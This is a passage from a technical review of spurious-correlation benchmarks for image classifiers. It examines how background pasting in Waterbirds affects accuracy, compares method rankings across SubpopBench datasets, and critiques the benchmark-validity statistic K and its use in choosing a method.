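Pasting birds onto unrelated habitats lowered accuracy on photographs in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The changes on CUB are close to the sampling error of about 0.4 points for its 5,794 test photographs, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. Habitat helps little when the bird is in plain view. When a large black box covered part of the bird, unrelated habitats lowered accuracy by up to 2.4 points, though they did not lower it for the transformer on CUB.

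The same augmentation gains 2.9 to 5.3 points on the birds against black, but part of that gain comes from familiarity with cut-out birds rather than independence from the background. The control uses composites on the birds' own habitats, which have the same cut edges but keep the link between species and scenery. These composites account for between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the gains. The control on ImageNet-9 showed almost no such effect, so its size depends on the network and the task.

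Nguyen and colleagues also found evidence that habitat affects accuracy, but it is harder to interpret. Adding habitat descriptions to CLIP's prompts raised its zero-shot accuracy by up to 1.1 points. Networks were 4 to 7 points less accurate on pictures of birds without visible habitat, such as birds in flight. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the missing habitat, but flying birds are also often small, blurred or photographed from below.

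An obvious check for a Waterbirds method is to train a classifier on Waterbirds and test it on the original CUB photographs. Photographers usually find waterbirds near water, so a classifier that relies on the background would do well on most of these photographs, and the check would mainly detect the small loss of accuracy from ignoring habitat. Detecting the benefit requires photographs of the rare groups, such as mallards on lawns or sparrows on a beach.

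Penalising a classifier for using the background makes sense only if the background's relation to the label won't hold where people use the classifier. The link between a species and the trees in front of one camera disappears at the next camera, but the link between a species and its habitat mostly remains. Gao and colleagues' best augmentation on iWildCam broke the first link and kept part of the second, and it beat indiscriminate pasting by 1.8 points. Making this distinction cannot improve a method's score on Waterbirds. On photographs, a method that discards habitat altogether loses a little accuracy when the bird is clear and probably more when it is not.

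## Whether different benchmarks rank methods alike

A given gain on Waterbirds does not correspond to a fixed gain on photographs. Waterbirds could still be used to choose a method if it ranked methods in the same order as other benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* and found that benchmarks often rank methods differently.

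### The methods in the comparison

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method they tried 16 random settings, kept the best one and reran it three times. Bell and colleagues analysed these published scores and then ran the methods themselves. They count 22 methods, but *Change is Hard* describes 20 and its full tables list 19.

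None of these methods pastes an object onto a new background, but two of them mix images. Mixup overlays two whole, partly transparent training images and blends their labels. LISA does the same but uses group labels to decide which images to blend. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, LISA and Mixup had identical scores on all 12 datasets (77.5% on Waterbirds). With the labels, LISA reached 88.7% and Mixup 78.2%, so LISA's lead comes from the labels, not the mixing. Most of the other methods give rare or difficult examples more influence during training.

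Bell and colleagues, who did not design their study to isolate pasting, tested no method that shares construction steps with a pasted test. Their results show how far a ranking on Waterbirds holds on other benchmarks for methods without that advantage, but they can't show whether background swapping ranks too high on Waterbirds.

### The best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++

For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues computed the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA were only mildly correlated. Waterbirds and NICO++, which has photographs of objects in varied settings, were negatively correlated, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, had the highest score on Waterbirds (91.0%) and the second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%, against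 37.6% for ERM).

That example is weaker than it looks because it depends on one method, DFR. The correlation recalculated from the 19 methods in the SubpopBench tables is −0.15, but it is +0.18 without DFR. DFR's result also depends on the conditions. When Yang and colleagues withheld group labels, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). In Bell and colleagues' runs, LISA led on Waterbirds (87.0%) and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, led on NICO++ (37.8%).

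Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is also noisy. SubpopBench uses 60 classes and six settings, so the score is the minimum over up to 360 groups, with about 50 test pictures in each. At 38% accuracy, 50 pictures give a sampling error of about seven points, more than the 5.8-point standard deviation between methods. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three runs, which suggests that one very small group determines the score.

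### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three properties that a benchmark for spurious correlations should have.

1. ERM failure: an ordinarily trained network should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. Discriminative power: the benchmark should give different methods different scores. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
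3. Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree with benchmarks that measure something similar, and disagree with those that don't.

The third test needs a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. The usual candidate is mutual information, which measures how strongly the misleading feature and the label go together in the data, but not how easily a network can detect either of them. Replacing every Waterbirds background with noise while keeping the group labels would leave the mutual information unchanged, although no network could use the background any more.

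Bell and colleagues therefore train two networks. One uses ERM. The other uses a reweighted loss in which each picture counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that a waterbird on land in Waterbirds counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Their statistic K compares the two on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{ERM})}$$

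Here X and Y are that group's pictures and correct labels, M_RW is the reweighted network and M_ERM is the ordinary one. If K is well above zero, the reweighted network gives the correct labels a much higher probability, so the correlation was a large part of what made the task hard. If K is near zero, reweighting makes little difference, and if K is negative, reweighting does harm. Bell and colleagues call K a Bayes factor, but they compute it as a likelihood ratio between two trained networks. If K is an average over pictures, as its small values suggest, the 1.32 on Waterbirds means that the reweighted network gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the ordinary one does.

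As intended, K rose as the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA was strengthened, fell as noise was added to the backgrounds, and rose as noise was added to the birds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO in the numerator gave nearly the same values of K (a correlation of 0.97). K also orders the benchmarks differently from mutual information. Normalised mutual information in SubpopBench is 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA, but K is higher for CelebA.

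Bell and colleagues score a benchmark's convergent validity by plotting its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in their K values and fitting a straight line. The score is how steeply the line falls, so a score of 0.41 means that agreement falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
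| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – |

Bell and colleagues made Animals vs. Plants as a control. Its misleading feature is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect. They conclude that ImageNet-9 fails all three tests and that Animals vs. Plants fails the third. They give no cut-off for any test, and MetaShift, which they keep, has the same discriminative power as Animals vs. Plants and not much more than ImageNet-9.

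The conclusion about ImageNet-9 applies only to the way SubpopBench uses it. SubpopBench has no background labels for these pictures, so group-balancing methods balance the nine classes instead. The classes are already equal in size, so reweighting does nothing. In the SubpopBench tables, the reweighted network has exactly the same score as ERM (81.0%), so K has to be close to zero however much the network relies on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found a background gap of 14.3 points in a network trained on the same pictures.

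Using K to judge agreement is also somewhat circular. K measures how much reweighting helps the worst group, and most of the ranked methods are forms of reweighting or resampling. Benchmarks with high K should therefore tend to rank the same methods highly, even if they have little else in common.

### Citybirds and shared-method variance

Bell and colleagues made their other benchmark, Citybirds, by running the code that Sagawa and colleagues released for Waterbirds and changing only the scenes. Streets and downtown areas replace one type of background, and farms and cultivated fields replace the other. The group sizes are the same. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K and the same convergent validity, which is the highest in the comparison.

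This is a reasonable check on K, since two versions of one task should get the same value. It is weak evidence that Waterbirds measures a general ability to ignore backgrounds, because the two benchmarks share their birds, outlines, paste operation, size of the rare groups and probably the three mislabelled species. If any of these favoured a particular method, it would do so on both benchmarks.

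Psychologists call this problem shared-method variance. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire and a sociability questionnaire may correlate because some people choose high numbers on any form, even if the two traits are unrelated. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each in several ways. Different kinds of measures of one trait should then agree better than measures of the same kind for different traits. For benchmarks, the training methods correspond to the people, and the way of making the pictures corresponds to the questionnaire. Waterbirds and Citybirds are made in nearly the same way, so methods may rank alike on both partly for that reason.

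Even so, the best method differs between benchmarks. LISA led on Waterbirds, but on Citybirds it scored 88.5%, below group DRO (89.5%) and reweighting (90.5%). With 642 pictures in each of the smaller test groups, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the best method on either benchmark is uncertain.

A fairer test of Waterbirds is to compare it with benchmarks made in other ways, and the SubpopBench tables have the data to do this for four of them. The correlations below are calculated from the published worst-group accuracies of the 19 methods. The last column recalculates each correlation without the method whose removal changes it most.

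| Compared with Waterbirds | Test pictures | Difference in K | Correlation | Without one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Photographs | 1.07 | 0.38 | 0.70 (MMD) |
| MetaShift | Photographs | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.59 (LfF) |
| ImageNet-9 | Composites | 1.33 | −0.22 | 0.00 (LISA) |
| NICO++ | Photographs | 1.79 | −0.15 | 0.18 (DFR) |

ImageNet-9 agrees least with Waterbirds, even though SubpopBench tests it on composites with random backgrounds. Bell and colleagues describe their version as the original pictures, so the test set in their runs may differ. CelebA and MetaShift contain nothing pasted and agree with Waterbirds better, which suggests that pasting is not what makes benchmarks agree. With 19 methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, and none of the four correlations does so until an outlier is removed. Still, they follow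 the difference in K more closely than whether a benchmark uses composites or photographs.

### Why NICO++ may disagree

The simplest explanation is that NICO++ poses a different problem. Its K is negative, so reweighting does not help there. Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation as a shift in Waterbirds but not in NICO++, where some combinations of object and setting appear only in the test. They put ImageNet-9 in the same category as NICO++ because its test backgrounds are new. A method that gives more weight to rare groups cannot do so for a group with no training pictures. Across their datasets, rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlation was the main shift, and lowered it by 0.4 points where the test contained unseen combinations.

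Waterbirds and NICO++ rank networks somewhat more alike than they rank methods. Yang and colleagues also trained 11 pretrained networks with ERM on both benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of worst-group accuracies is 0.44, though 11 networks are too few to support a firm conclusion. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures came first on both, with 82.7% on Waterbirds and 50.0% on NICO++.

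Low K cannot explain every reversal. The photographs in SpuCoAnimals have as strong a spurious correlation as Waterbirds, and the large gains from reweighting on SpuCoAnimals suggest a high K. Yet five of the methods that Joshi and colleagues ran on both datasets rank in nearly the opposite order. SPARE, which infers the groups from an ordinarily trained network, came first on Waterbirds and last on SpuCoAnimals, while PDE went from third to first. Pasting may be part of the reason, but so may the larger number of classes in SpuCoAnimals and the different pretrained network.

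Joshi and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment, in which the ranking of methods changes although the type of picture doesn't. They made two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun, with four classes and 16 groups. The misleading feature varies little in one version, so a network learns it early in training, and varies more in the other, where the network learns it later. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

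| Method | Feature learned early | Feature learned late |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| JTT | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| DFR | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| Balanced groups | 64.4 | 69.9 |

Balancing the groups trails SPARE by 1.9 points in the first column, which is within the noise, and beats it by 7.7 points in the second. JTT and SPARE both infer the groups from a network's behaviour, and they do this less well when the network learns the misleading feature late. Water and forest backgrounds are easy to learn, so Waterbirds probably overstates how well such methods work. A photographic benchmark with equally simple backgrounds would have the same bias, because it doesn't come from the pasted edges.

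### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues used K to choose a method. A practitioner computes K for a new dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and uses the method that did best there. They compared this with two simpler rules. Choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks selects group DRO, and averaging over only the valid ones selects ReSample, which draws examples from each group equally often.

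They tried the recipe on eight image datasets. One was Dollar Street, photographs of household objects from around the world, which they set up as a 42-class task. Its groups are geographic regions, and earlier work had found that vision models do worse on the non-Western ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is misleading.

| Dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
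|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | Waterbirds |
| CMNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | CMNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | NICO++ |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |

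Bell and colleagues report that the recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++. The margins are small, and on average the recipe does half a point worse than using ReSample everywhere. This deficit comes entirely from MetaShift, where the recipe selected LISA based on CMNIST and scored 7.7 points below ReSample. On the other seven datasets, it beat ReSample by about half a point on average. Animals vs. Plants and ImageNet-9 have K values much closer to MetaShift's than CMNIST does, but Bell and colleagues had already excluded them as invalid.

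The gain on Waterbirds is the least informative entry because it comes from a copy of the same benchmark. The CheXpert row is better evidence that a ranking can carry over to images made in another way. Reweighting, the best method on birds pasted into city and country scenes, reached 74.0% on chest X-rays, 2.1 points above group DRO and 1.1 points below the best method for that dataset. The X-rays aren't made by pasting, so shared construction can't explain this agreement.

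On Dollar Street the recipe beat group DRO by 0.6 points, too small a gap to show which is better. The benchmark's K is low, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for spurious correlations are suited to differences between regions. A stove in one country may look unlike the stoves in the training photographs, and ignoring the kitchen around it would not help a classifier recognise it.
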